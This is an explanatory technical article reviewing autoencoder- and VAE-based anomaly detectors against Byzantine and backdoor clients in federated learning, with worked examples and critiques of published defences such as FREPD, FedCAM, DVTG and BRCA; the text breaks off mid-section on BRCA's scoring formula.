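# Anomaly detection against Byzantine clients in federated learning, and what has been proved about it

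## Federated learning, Byzantine clients and the idea of detection

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with their owners. A central server keeps the shared model. The participants, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. They train copies of the model on their own data and send back only the result. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, and pointed out that the photos people take and the text they type would make good training material but are often too private or too bulky to collect in a data centre. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) lists Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's Siri and a reinsurance risk-prediction service from the Chinese bank WeBank among later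 deployments.

Federated learning keeps clients' data from the server, so the server cannot check whether a client trained honestly, and a single bad client can spoil the model for everyone. One defence trains an anomaly detector on data that the server holds and drops the client updates that look abnormal. This does well in many published experiments, but those results do not prove that it works, especially when honest clients hold very different data.

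### One round of training

A neural network contains a large number of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training lowers the loss, a measure of the network's error on a set of examples, by moving the weights in small steps against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Federated training does this in rounds. At the start of round $t$ the server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current weights $w_t$. Each chosen client $k$ makes several passes over its own $n_k$ examples, arrives at new weights $w_{t+1}^k$, and sends these (or the change from $w_t$) to the server. This message is the client update. The server then combines the updates by federated averaging, or FedAvg:

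$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Here $n$ is the total number of examples that the participating clients hold, so a client with 300 examples counts three times as much as a client with 100. The server sends the new weights to the next batch of clients, and the cycle repeats.

Averaging the weights of two networks need not give a good network. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small networks on separate sets of 600 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The average was bad when the two networks had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it had a clearly lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. FedAvg depends on this second case, since every client begins the round from the same $w_t$.

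### Byzantine clients

A Byzantine client is one that may send anything. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, take the term from a 1982 paper on distributed computing by Lamport and co-authors, and list crashes, faulty hardware, unreliable connections and malice among the causes. Proofs usually assume a worst-case attacker. In the model of Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, the faulty machines know all the data in the system and the server's program, including its random bits. They can collude, and the attacker may take over a different set of machines in every round.

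Plain averaging has no resistance to this. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that one Byzantine client can force any weighted average to any value it likes. The proof is a line of algebra. If the server computes $\sum_i \lambda_i V_i$ from the vectors $V_1,\dots,V_n$ and the last client wants the result to be $U$, it sends

$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U - \sum_{i<n} \lambda_i V_i\Big)$$

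If nine of ten equally weighted clients send the number 1 and the tenth sends −59, the average is −5. Blanchard and colleagues add that the server could cancel the damage by setting $\lambda_n$ to zero if it had a way to find out which client is Byzantine.

An untargeted attack makes the model worse overall, for instance by flipping the sign of every number in an update or by adding random noise. A backdoor attack plants one particular error and leaves the model's general performance alone. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning*, simulated attackers who taught a digit classifier to read 7 as 5, and others who taught a tweet classifier to rate any message containing the words "I ate a sandwich" as positive. Rodríguez-Barroso, Jiménez López and colleagues (2022), in *Survey on Federated Learning Threats*, observe that backdoors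 are stealthier because they hardly change the accuracy figures that a server would normally watch. A client that may send anything can carry out either kind of attack, but much of the literature reserves "Byzantine attack" for the untargeted kind.

### Clients with different data

If the training examples were assigned to clients at random, the clients' data would be independent and identically distributed (iid), and each client's loss would on average equal the overall loss. Real clients' data is rarely iid, since a phone, for example, holds what its owner photographs and types. McMahan and colleagues note that in the non-iid case a client's loss may be an arbitrarily bad approximation to the overall loss.

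Label skew, where clients hold different classes of example, is the form of non-iid data that matters most here. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning via Credibility Assessment on Non-IID Data* (Zhai, Ren and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of face recognition, where each user mostly has pictures of their own face. Experimenters imitate this with MNIST by sorting the images by digit, cutting the sorted list into 200 pieces of 300 images and giving each client two pieces. Most clients then have images of only two digits. Even an honest client sends an update that favours 3s and 8s if those are the only digits in its data.

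Proofs need a number for how far apart the clients are. The usual one is the heterogeneity $\zeta^2$, the mean squared distance between the honest clients' gradients and their average. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, assume that this distance stays under a fixed ceiling wherever training may lead. If $G$ is the set of honest clients, $f_j$ the loss of client $j$ and $f$ the average of the honest losses, the assumption reads

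$$\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{j \in G} \big\|\nabla f_j(x) - \nabla f(x)\big\|^2 \le \zeta^2 \quad \text{for all } x$$

When $\zeta^2 = 0$, the exact gradients of all honest clients point in the same direction. $\zeta^2$ is different from sampling noise, which is the error a client makes by estimating its gradient from a small batch of examples. Larger batches reduce sampling noise but not $\zeta^2$, because a client whose images show only two digits still has only those digits however many images it uses.

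### Robust aggregation and the missing typical client

The earliest defences, known as robust aggregation, kept every client in the system but replaced the average of their updates with a rule less easily moved by extreme values. Krum, from Blanchard and colleagues, scores each update by its squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, where $n$ is the number of clients and $f$ the number that are Byzantine, and keeps only the update with the lowest score. It requires $2f+2<n$. Chen and colleagues average the updates in small batches and take the geometric median of those averages, which is the point with the smallest total distance to them. The geometric median stays close to the honest values if these form a large enough majority and lie close together. The trimmed mean of Yin and colleagues drops a fixed share of the largest and smallest values in each coordinate and averages the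 rest.

MultiKrum averages several of the best-scoring updates, whereas Krum keeps only one. It was popular in practice long before Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) gave the first proof that it is robust, in *Byzantine Machine Learning*.

The original analyses of Krum, the geometric median and the trimmed mean assume that honest clients draw their data, or their gradients, from one distribution. Honest updates then cluster around a true value, which a rule can recover by finding the cluster. With non-iid data there may be no cluster. Karimireddy and colleagues show this with a small example. Let 21 honest clients each hold one number, eleven of them −1 and ten of them +1. The true mean is −1/21, or about −0.05. The median is −1, and so is the geometric median, which is the same thing in one dimension. Krum must pick one of the clients' own values, and it also picks −1 because the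 clients at −1 have more close neighbours. Even without an attack, both medians and Krum discard almost half of the clients' information. The trimmed mean is closer to the true mean here (dropping four values from each end leaves an average of about −0.08), but the more it trims, the closer it comes to the median. If each client's loss is half the squared distance from its number, the heterogeneity $\zeta^2$ in this example is just under 1.

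The same thing happens in real training. Karimireddy and colleagues ran 20 clients with no attackers on a version of MNIST in which each successive digit was rarer than the one before. With iid data, averaging, Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median all reached about 98 or 99 per cent accuracy. With non-iid data, averaging stayed at 98.75 per cent, while Krum fell to 89.9, the geometric median to 82.6 and the coordinate-wise median to 80.4. Models trained with these three rules had in effect learned only the two or three most common digits. A defence that loses this much accuracy when there is no attack is hard to recommend for phones or hospitals, and this loss is the main reason some researchers turned to detection.

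### Detecting instead of tolerating

Robust aggregation combines updates without deciding which clients are Byzantine. Krum discards every update but one, including honest ones, and the geometric median limits a hostile update's influence but does not remove it. Detection, which Blanchard and colleagues mention in passing, identifies the Byzantine clients, gives them no weight, and averages the rest as FedAvg would. If the detector is right, the hostile updates have no influence and the client with the rare digits is still included in the average.

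Li, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Abnormal Client Behavior Detection in Federated Learning*, describe their work as the first to bring this approach to federated learning. An older clustering method, AUROR, had sorted updates into a benign and a suspicious group in a related setting, but Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues note that it could fail to find the groups when data are non-iid. Li, Cheng and colleagues had practical reasons for detecting attackers, besides improving accuracy. A server that knows which clients misbehaved can report them, withhold the finished model from them and refuse to pay them. Krum and the trimmed mean also require the server to know the share of attackers in advance, which is impossible in federated learning.

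Detection risks false exclusion, the removal of an honest client's update. Under label skew, the excluded client may be one of the few that hold a given class, and the model then never learns it. Detection can also miss attackers who take care not to stand out. Li and colleagues seem too optimistic in their 2020 paper when they argue that such attackers face a dilemma, because a small change to an update does little harm once the server has averaged it with the others, and a large change gives them away. Yin and colleagues had already warned that Byzantine machines sending only moderate values, which are hard to detect, can still cause a significant loss of performance. The dilemma also constrains patient attackers less, since Karimireddy and colleagues describe attacks that add a small, consistent bias in every round until the accumulated bias wrecks the model.

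### Anomaly detection with an autoencoder

A server cannot collect examples of every possible attack, but it can learn roughly what updates from normal training look like. One-class anomaly detection fits a model to normal examples alone and flags whatever fits badly.

The usual model for this purpose is an autoencoder, a neural network whose encoder compresses the input to a short code and whose decoder rebuilds an approximation of the input from that code. Because the code is too short to hold everything, the network must learn the regularities of its training examples to rebuild them well, and it does poorly on inputs that lack those regularities. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error, the squared distance $\|x - \tilde{x}\|^2$ between the input $x$ and its rebuilt version $\tilde{x}$. A variational autoencoder (VAE) does the same with a probability distribution in place of a fixed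 code.

In a toy example, an update consists of two numbers, and the second is roughly twice the first in normal training. A well-trained autoencoder with a code of one number might compute $z = (x_1 + 2x_2)/5$, set $z$ to zero if it is negative (a standard step in neural networks), and rebuild the update as $(z, 2z)$.

| Client update | Code | Rebuilt update | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
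| Typical honest client: (1, 2.1) | 1.04 | (1.04, 2.08) | 0.002 |
| The same update with its signs flipped: (−1, −2.1) | 0 | (0, 0) | 5.41 |
| Honest client with unusual data: (2, 1) | 0.8 | (0.8, 1.6) | 1.8 |

The flipped update stands out, but the honest client with unusual data also has an error 900 times that of the typical one. A cut-off at 3 would keep this client and remove the attacker, while a cut-off at 1 would remove both, and the server can't determine from the autoencoder which to choose. The same difficulty arises in practice, where client updates have thousands or millions of coordinates and autoencoders are far more flexible. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that on non-iid data it is hard to judge whether a difference between updates comes from an attack or from the data.

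### The criticism of 2021

Zhai and colleagues at Tongji University in Shanghai introduced their own detector by criticizing the first one, which they call Abnormal. They say that Abnormal was trained on the test set, the portion of a benchmark that researchers hold back for the final evaluation. A real server would not have such data and could hardly find a substitute that covered almost all the clients' distributions. They also object that the detector never changes after this training, although it was trained on only a tiny part of the data it must evaluate. Finally, they say that the paper on Abnormal gives neither a reason nor a theoretical proof that the method can withstand Byzantine attacks when the data are non-iid.

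Zhai and colleagues' remark about the test set applies to a different paper from the one they criticize. They use "Abnormal" to mean the 2019 paper, in which Li and colleagues trained the autoencoder on client updates that the server had accumulated before detection began. The same group used test data in the 2020 paper, where they trained ordinary models centrally on the test portions of their three datasets and fed the resulting weights to the detector. Zhai and colleagues cite the 2020 paper for the same premise in their introduction, so they seem to have confused the two. The objection does have force against the 2020 detector. Li and colleagues say that a suitable public dataset is generally available in practice, which may be so, but the test portion of the benchmark on which the clients train is a closer match than most servers could hope for. The 2019 detector has a different problem,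 since the paper describes no step to ensure that the accumulated updates came from honest clients.

Neither paper proves which honest updates its detector will accept. The 2019 experiments did use non-iid data, with each client holding one person's handwriting. The 2020 paper offers some empirical support. Its plots of the detector's codes show that honest clients' own data shift their updates only a little, compared with the distance between malicious updates and those from central training. But the plots cover only one attack on each of two datasets, so they don't establish that the detector will always accept honest clients. The critics, Zhai and colleagues, also support their own detector with experiments and prove no theorem about it.

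## How a detector is trained on server-side data

Li and colleagues' 2019 detector takes its examples of normal training from stored client updates, while their 2020 detector takes them from the server's own central training. The choice matters because the detector later measures every honest client against these examples.

### The 2019 autoencoder

Li and colleagues wanted to protect an image classifier for FEMNIST, a collection of about 800,000 handwritten characters in 62 classes. Each of its 3,500 writers represents one client. The classifier starts with two convolutional layers, which slide small filters over the image to detect strokes and edges. Next comes a dense layer of 1,024 units, each connected to every output of the previous layer, and then a final layer with one output per class.

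The server stores the weights from $N$ earlier client updates,

$$\mathcal{D} = \{w_{-1}^1,\, w_{-1}^2,\, \dots,\, w_{-1}^N\}$$

where the subscript −1 means only that the weights date from before detection. Li and colleagues give no value for $N$. The server then shortens each entry to a surrogate vector of 3,000 numbers, which it takes at random from the last convolutional layer.

Using the weights from one layer instead of the full classifier saves a great deal of computation. The autoencoder's first hidden layer has 64 units, each connected to every input, so 3,000 inputs require 192,000 connections. The full classifier may have 1.7 million weights, which would require more than 100 million connections at the input and as many again at the output. To support their choice of layer, Li and colleagues cite research that used a network's weights to predict its later performance.

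The autoencoder compresses each surrogate vector from 3,000 numbers to 32 and then rebuilds it, using hidden layers of 64, 32, 32 and 64 units. The server trains the autoencoder on batches of 32 surrogate vectors to reduce the mean squared error between each vector and its reconstruction. At every step it switches off a random fifth of the units (dropout), a common precaution against memorizing the examples. After training, the server shortens each new client update to 3,000 numbers, as it did the training vectors, and runs it through the autoencoder. It uses the reconstruction error to help set the client's weight in the average.

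Every client and every round must use the same 3,000 positions, because the autoencoder learns which values to expect at each position. Li and colleagues don't mention this, but the method would make little sense otherwise. The server must also be able to read each update separately. Li and colleagues say that their approach works even when clients hide their updates behind additive masks, though they present only the case without encryption. Such masks are meant to stop the server from reading individual updates and cancel out when the updates are summed, so it is unclear what the autoencoder would take as input.

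### What the surrogate vector leaves out

Li and colleagues do not give the size of their classifier, but it can be calculated from the layers they list. FEMNIST images are 28 by 28 pixels. If the convolutional layers pad the image to preserve its size, two pooling steps shrink it to 7 by 7. With 32 channels, the dense layer then receives 1,568 inputs. The parameter count is as follows.

| Layer of the classifier | Parameters | Coordinates in the surrogate vector |
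|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 320 | 0 |
| Last convolutional layer | 9,248 | 3,000 |
| Dense layer, 1,024 units | 1,606,656 | 0 |
| Output layer, 62 classes | 63,550 | 0 |
| Total | 1,679,774 | 3,000 |

The surrogate vector covers 0.18 per cent of the classifier's parameters. Without padding, the image shrinks to 5 by 5, the total number of parameters falls to 893,342 and the vector's share rises to 0.34 per cent. In both cases the autoencoder receives about a third of the last convolutional layer and nothing from the dense and output layers, which hold about 99 per cent of the parameters.

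A sample this small is enough to catch some attacks. A client that flips the sign of its weights or adds random noise to them changes all of them, so almost any 3,000 coordinates will show the damage. If the changes are spread evenly over the $M$ coordinates of an update, a random sample of $m$ coordinates contains on average a share $m/M$ of the squared distance between two updates. This share is the same whether both updates are honest or one is hostile, so the two distances keep about the same ratio in the sample. The 2019 experiments used both attacks as well as gradient ascent, in which the client trains in the direction that raises the loss, which also changes every layer.

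The detector has no defence against a client that tampers only with the output layer. Suppose a client trains honestly and then swaps the weights that lead to the output for 5 with those that lead to the output for 7. Its model reads every 5 as a 7 and every 7 as a 5. The swap changes 2,050 parameters, none of them in the surrogate vector, so the reconstruction error is the same as for the honest update. Averaging over twenty clients would dilute the swap, but the client can enlarge the change by any amount without affecting its score.

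To do this, an attacker needs to know only that the server samples the convolutional layer. Chen and colleagues assume a worst-case attacker who knows the server's program and its random bits. That attacker would know which 3,000 positions the server samples and could alter the rest of that layer too.

Sampling from the whole model would make this attack harder to hide. If the server drew its 3,000 coordinates from all 1.68 million, the swap would affect three or four of them on average. That might expose a greatly exaggerated change, but a modest one could easily go unnoticed among the rest.

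### The 2020 variational autoencoder

The server makes training examples for Li and colleagues' second detector by training the task model on a public dataset and saving the weights after every update step. A run of 5,000 steps would give 5,000 examples, ranging from nearly random weights to nearly final ones. Because the server produces all the examples itself, it doesn't have to trust any client, and it can have the detector ready before the first federated round.

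The server again randomly samples the saved weights to form shorter surrogate vectors. The 2020 paper doesn't give the length of these vectors, so readers can't calculate what fraction of the weights they cover, although they can for the 2019 model. The detector is a VAE with two 500-unit layers and a 100-dimensional code, which makes it much larger than the 2019 autoencoder.

In a VAE the encoder turns an input $x$ into a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each coordinate of the code. The VAE then draws a random code $z = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ comes from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and the decoder rebuilds the input from $z$. Training maximizes

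$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The term $\log p(x \mid z)$ is high when the decoder reconstructs $x$ well. With the usual Gaussian decoder, it is the negative squared reconstruction error, up to constants. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a penalty that grows as the distribution of the code, $q(z \mid x)$, moves away from the standard normal distribution $p(z)$. For a single coordinate it equals $\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2)$, which is 0 when $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$, and 2 when $\mu = 2$ and $\sigma = 1$. Because the code is noisy, neighbouring codes have to decode to similar outputs, which makes it harder for the VAE to memorize individual training examples.

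*基于β-VAE 的联邦学习异常更新检测算法* (2024), a Chinese paper on detecting abnormal updates, replaces the VAE with a β-VAE, which multiplies the penalty by a constant β. The aim was to improve on existing autoencoder detectors, which were hard to train and limited in what they could detect. The server also suppresses random attributes of the training samples before fitting the detector.

### Why honest updates should look normal

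Li and colleagues expected their detector to work because honest clients and the server pursue the same goal. Central training on well-mixed data gives weights with no bias towards any client. An honest client's weights differ from these by a bias from its own data, while a malicious client's weights differ by whatever the attack requires. If the bias is small and the change made by the attack is large, a VAE that has learned to rebuild centrally trained weights should also rebuild honest clients' weights fairly well, and malicious ones badly.

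The claim that the bias is small is based on plots of the detector's codes. These plots reduce 100 dimensions to two, so they can hide an overlap or exaggerate a gap. The server also excludes clients by their reconstruction error, which can be high even when a code is in the usual region.

Later papers disagree about whether this claim has been proved. Gu, He and colleagues (2021), in *FREPD*, write that "it is proved" that malicious updates have much larger reconstruction errors. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2022) say Li and colleagues' key assumption is that malicious updates are statistically distinguishable from benign ones. Zhang and colleagues are right to call it an assumption, because Li and colleagues support it with plots and experiments but do not prove it.

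The assumption that centrally trained weights resemble those of honest clients is doubtful when clients' data differ. Every step of the central run uses data from all classes, so the VAE never trains on the weights of a client that holds only 3s and 8s. Honest clients also train on their own data before they report, and the more steps they take, the further their weights can drift from those of central training. In the 2019 experiments, an average client had 229 images and made 20 passes over them in batches of 16, or almost 300 steps on one person's handwriting. The central run includes no comparable period of training on one person's data.

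McMahan and colleagues found that averaging two networks gave a bad result if they had started from different random weights, which suggests that such networks do not match coordinate by coordinate. A detector that compares coordinates would therefore do best if the server's central training run started from the same weights as the federated one.

### Learning from the first rounds

Gu and colleagues used a VAE like the 2020 one but trained it on client updates, as Li and colleagues had done in 2019. In their system, FREPD, the server collects the updates from the first five rounds, shortens them by random sampling and fits the VAE to them. It also fits a probability distribution to the reconstruction errors of these early updates, which it uses to help evaluate later updates.

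In FREPD, Gu and colleagues fill a gap in the 2019 design by explicitly assuming that no devices are malicious at the beginning, since adversaries need time to compromise them. This is plausible if an attacker has to break into other people's phones, but if he registers his own phones on the first day, the assumption fails and the VAE learns to treat his updates as normal.

Five rounds also yield few examples. With 20 clients per round, as in the 2019 experiments, the server would have only 100 updates to train the detector on. All of them would come from the start of training, when the model changes fastest, but the detector must judge updates from much later rounds.

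The FREPD experiments tested the detector on attacks that are easy to spot, even in a random sample of coordinates. One attack added noise with a standard deviation of 20 to every weight, and another set every weight to 100, whereas most weights in a typical trained network are well below 1. Gu and colleagues also tried model replacement, a backdoor attack in which the client magnifies the difference between the current global model and a poisoned one so that the poisoned model survives the averaging. The magnification makes this attack easier to detect than an ordinary backdoor.

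*GShield* (2025) also learns a baseline first and then filters updates, but it doesn't use an autoencoder. The server groups updates by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between them and not their length, and fits a Gaussian distribution to the benign ones. It then excludes updates that deviate strongly from this distribution.

### The conditional variational autoencoder

Normal weights in round 5 differ from normal weights in round 50. A conditional VAE can account for this because its encoder and decoder receive an additional input $y$, such as the round number, and learn what is normal given $y$. Gu and Yang (2021), two members of the FREPD team, proposed such a detector in *Detecting Malicious Model Updates from Federated Learning on Conditional Variational Autoencoder*.

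In each round of *FedCAM* (Bellafqira, Coatrieux and colleagues, 2024), the server forms a surrogate vector $s_k$ for every client $k$, computes the geometric median $g$ of these vectors and subtracts it from each. It then passes the difference $s_k - g$ and the round number to the conditional VAE, which it has not trained beforehand. Bellafqira and colleagues explain that the reconstruction error is near zero for inputs near zero and large for inputs far from zero.

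This removes the need for clean examples, but it also removes most of the reason for using an autoencoder. An untrained network has learned no regularities, so it cannot rebuild one large input better than another. If its output stays close to zero, the reconstruction error is roughly

$$\|(s_k - g) - 0\|^2 = \|s_k - g\|^2$$

which is the squared distance from the geometric median. The server could compute that without any network. The round number can hardly help either, since the network has had no chance to learn what it means.

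On this description, the detector has the same weakness as the geometric median on non-iid data. In Karimireddy and colleagues' example of 21 honest clients, eleven are at −1 and ten are at +1. The geometric median is −1, so subtracting it leaves 0 for the eleven and 2 for the ten, and the errors are about 0 and 4. Any cut-off between these values excludes ten honest clients. Robust aggregation would also have removed these clients' influence, but without labelling them as Byzantine.

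### Activation maps instead of weights

Bellafqira and colleagues object to surrogate vectors because a backdoor may alter the weights only slightly. In their own detector, FedCAM, the server keeps a secret set of 100 labelled images, called the trigger set. It runs each client's model on these images and records the activation map, which is the output of one hidden layer.

The server first trains a model of the same design as the clients' models on the trigger set, saving a copy after every pass over the data. It computes the activation maps of all the copies, subtracts their geometric median and fits a VAE, conditioned on each image's label, to the differences. The VAE is small, with an eight-dimensional latent code. In each federated round, the server computes activation maps for all the clients' models, subtracts the geometric median of these maps and measures the VAE's reconstruction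 error on the differences.

The subtraction means different things in training and in use. In training, the maps vary because one model improves from pass to pass, whereas in use they vary because different clients have trained on different data in the same round. The VAE therefore learns how a model changes over time but is applied to differences between clients. Bellafqira and colleagues tested FedCAM only on iid data, where honest clients differ very little, and left non-iid data for future work.

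FedCAM also cannot detect an attack that changes only the last layer. The classifier in the experiments has layers of 256, 128 and 10 units, and the server records the output of the middle one, which does not depend on the last. A client could swap the last layer's weights for two digits, as in the example above, without changing its activation maps. Bellafqira and colleagues tested a backdoor in which a white square made the model classify an 8 as a 3, but it came from training on altered images, which can change all the layers.

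The trigger images came from the test portion of MNIST, which Bellafqira and colleagues consider public. FedCAM needs far fewer images than the central training of 2020, and a server's operator could more easily collect 100 by hand. But Zhai and colleagues' objection to using test data still applies to the experiments.

Zheng, Li and colleagues also moved away from raw weights, because newer attacks evade detectors based on the Euclidean distance between updates. They combine an autoencoder with Grad-CAM, a technique that produces a heat map of the parts of an image that most influenced a network's answer. Hostile weights can lie as close to the average as honest ones, but the hope is that models using them will still process images differently.

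### Generating data for an audit

If the server had labelled test data, it could measure the accuracy of each client's model without needing the autoencoder. Several designs try to generate such data with a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN has a generator, which turns random numbers into artificial examples, and a discriminator, which learns to tell these from real ones. The two train against each other until the artificial examples are hard to distinguish from real ones.

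*PDGAN* (2019) uses a GAN to reconstruct training data from the clients' model updates, and the server then measures each client's accuracy on the reconstructed data. *Detecting and mitigating poisoning attacks in federated learning using generative adversarial networks* also has the server generate audit data during federated training, then use the accuracy of clients' models on that data to identify and remove adversaries. With either method, the server does not need to find a public dataset. But if the reconstructions are good, the server obtains something close to the private data that federated learning was supposed to keep from it.

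*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2025) uses the global model as the discriminator of a conditional GAN, whose generator produces examples of a requested class. The server validates client updates on these synthetic examples, so it needs no outside dataset. The quality of this validation depends on the global model, which is poor in the early rounds. An attack that gets through in one round could also distort the data the server uses to check updates in the next.

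In FedGuard, as Bellafqira and colleagues describe it, each client trains a conditional VAE on its own data alongside the shared model and sends the decoder to the server. The server uses the decoders to generate synthetic audit data and excludes models that perform badly on it. Bellafqira and colleagues object that this requires a lot of communication and computation from the clients, and that the synthetic data could reveal private information. A hostile client can also send a bad decoder, which corrupts the data used to test the other clients' models.

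An accuracy audit needs no assumption about how far apart honest weights lie, but label skew can still make an honest model score poorly. After many passes of training on 3s and 8s, a client's model may classify every digit as one of the two. It would then score 20 per cent on an audit set with equal numbers of all ten digits, while a model with random weights would score about 10 per cent, so the cut-off would have to lie between those scores. The audit can also miss backdoors, since a backdoored model may well score higher than an honest but specialized one.

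*FedREDefense* evaluates each update on its own, using a reconstruction error to estimate how likely the update is to have come from genuine training. It does not compare clients with one another or with a common standard, and it does not require clients to have similar data or honest clients to be in the majority. A client with only two digits in its data should therefore pass if it really trained on them. But a client that relabels its 7s as 5s and then trains normally also produces its update by genuine training, so this kind of test provides much less evidence against it.

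## Difficulties in training the detector, and proposed repairs

A detector can fail because its training examples do not match the clients' data, because attackers supplied some of the examples, or because the shared model has changed since the server collected them. Even with good examples, an autoencoder can miss attacks because it sometimes accurately reconstructs inputs that are nothing like those examples. Researchers have proposed repairs for all of these problems, but a repair for one often leaves another in place or makes it worse.

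### Server-side data that cover the clients

If a server trains its detector on the digits 0 to 8, honest updates from clients that hold 9s may look abnormal, because the weights a network uses to recognize a 9 never occur in the training examples.

There is little direct evidence on how close the match has to be. In *FedIDM*, Yang, Lv and colleagues (2026) tested FLTrust, a defence that uses a small root dataset to assign trust scores to client updates. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, the trained model misclassified between 34 and 76 per cent of the test images, depending on the attack. They attribute this to a root dataset that deviated from the clients' overall data. However, they don't report varying the root dataset on its own, and half of the participating clients were malicious in the attacked rounds, so there may be other causes.

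A benchmark's test set matches the clients' data unrealistically well, and researchers also use it to measure the finished model's accuracy. If the server has already used test images to choose which updates to keep, the measured accuracy may be too high, because the server has favoured updates that work well on those images. This effect is probably small when the server uses a few hundred of 10,000 test images.

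### Attackers' updates among the examples

Li and colleagues trained their 2019 detector on stored client updates, some of which could have come from attackers. A simple case shows the damage this can do. Suppose that honest updates all lie close to some vector $m$, that 30 per cent of the stored updates have flipped signs and lie close to $-m$, and that the autoencoder is linear with a code of one number. Such an autoencoder learns the direction in which its examples vary most. The stored updates average $0.4m$, and their variance along the line from $-m$ to $m$ is

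$$4 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 \times \|m\|^2 = 0.84\,\|m\|^2$$

The autoencoder learns the line through $m$ and $-m$ and reconstructs both equally well, unless honest clients differ from one another by about as much as $m$ differs from $-m$. A weaker attack would distort the training less, so contamination does the most harm with the attacks that a cleanly trained detector would catch most easily.

*Anomaly Detection and Attack Mitigation in Federated Learning* (Huang, 2025), a master's thesis at York University, describes the same problem in VAEs, which learn both honest and malicious updates, so the gap in reconstruction error between them disappears. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) cites several studies in which autoencoders easily reconstructed anomalies that were in their training data. FREPD avoids the problem only by assuming that all clients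 are honest at the start.

Huang proposes using one VAE to filter the training examples for a second. The method, DVTG (Dual-VAE with Truncated Gaussian), trains the first VAE on all the updates from the early rounds. The server ranks these updates by reconstruction error and trains the second VAE on the half with the lowest errors, on the assumption that fewer than half of the clients are malicious. In later rounds, the server excludes any client whose error is more than two standard deviations above the mean error of that half. The second VAE has a truncated Gaussian prior, a normal distribution cut off at −2.5 and 2.5 in each coordinate of the code, which should stop extreme updates from stretching the range of codes.

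In the experiments, 100 clients trained a small network on MNIST, and most clients had images of only two digits. The attackers flipped the signs of their updates or added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. In the table, precision is the share of excluded clients that were attackers, and recall is the share of attackers that the server excluded.

| Attack | Share of attackers | Single VAE: precision, recall | DVTG: precision, recall |
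|---|---|---|---|
| Sign flipping | 10% | 0.845, 0.804 | 0.943, 0.899 |
| Sign flipping | 20% | 0.850, 0.771 | 0.922, 0.903 |
| Sign flipping | 30% | 0.923, 0.782 | 0.919, 0.906 |
| Added noise | 10% | 0.899, 0.826 | 0.991, 0.953 |
| Added noise | 20% | 0.872, 0.842 | 0.995, 0.951 |
| Added noise | 30% | 0.856, 0.800 | 0.996, 0.966 |

DVTG caught more attackers than the single VAE in every case. When 30 per cent of the clients flipped signs, the model's accuracy fell to about 50 per cent without a defence but stayed near 90 per cent with DVTG, even though DVTG missed roughly one attacker in ten. The size of the improvement is less certain than the table suggests, because some of the thesis's other figures are inconsistent with these. For example, the single VAE's precision and recall against 10 per cent of noisy clients imply an F1 score (a combination of the two) of 0.86, but the thesis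 gives 0.76.

The truncated prior may have contributed little. A standard normal variable falls outside ±2.5 only about 1.2 per cent of the time, so truncating it there barely changes the distribution. Huang did not test a second VAE with an ordinary prior, so the gain could come entirely from training on the selected half.

When clients' data differ, honest clients with rare data tend to have high errors, so the server leaves them out of the half it keeps, and the second VAE is never trained on their updates. The MNIST experiment hardly tests this problem, because the ten digits were about equally common and every client was unusual in much the same way. Each client also made only one pass over its data per round, which kept honest updates close together. DVTG also keeps the second VAE fixed after the early rounds, so the detector can still go out of date.

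### A detector that goes out of date

Normal weights change during training. The 2020 detector of Li and colleagues partly accounts for this because its examples come from every stage of a central training run, but the server never updates the detector afterwards.

Zhai and colleagues compared a fixed detector, their version of Li and colleagues' design, with their own detector, which the server adapts in every round. Ten clients, two of them Byzantine, trained a network on CIFAR-10, with two classes of image per client. In each round, the detection scores were turned into probabilities that each client was honest and compared with the truth using cross-entropy loss, which is low when the detector is confident and right. The fixed detector's loss started low and rose during training, while the adapted detector's loss started higher and fell below it. This happened under all three attacks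 they tried, which were sign flipping, added noise and sending the same value for every weight.

The curves are consistent with the idea that a fixed detector goes out of date, but other differences between the two detectors could also explain them. The detectors had different initial training data and belonged to different defences, which would have produced different global models and so different client updates. A fairer test would have compared the adaptive detector with a copy of it frozen after initial training. Zhai and colleagues also found that their detector did better as the clients' data became more skewed, which is the opposite of what one would expect, and they do not explain why.

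### How BRCA adapts its detector

In BRCA, the full method of Zhai and colleagues, every client sends the server a small part of its data before training starts, between 1 and 10 per cent in the experiments. The server pre-trains an autoencoder on a different dataset, which removes the need for a test set. For MNIST, that dataset was 20,000 lower-case letters. For CIFAR-10, it was images of things that CIFAR-10 does not contain, such as lamps, lobsters and mountains. The autoencoder's input is the weights of the last convolutional layer.

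In each round, the server gives every client $k$ a detection score based on its reconstruction error $Err_k$:

$$e_k = \exp\!\left(-2\,\frac{Err_k - \mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

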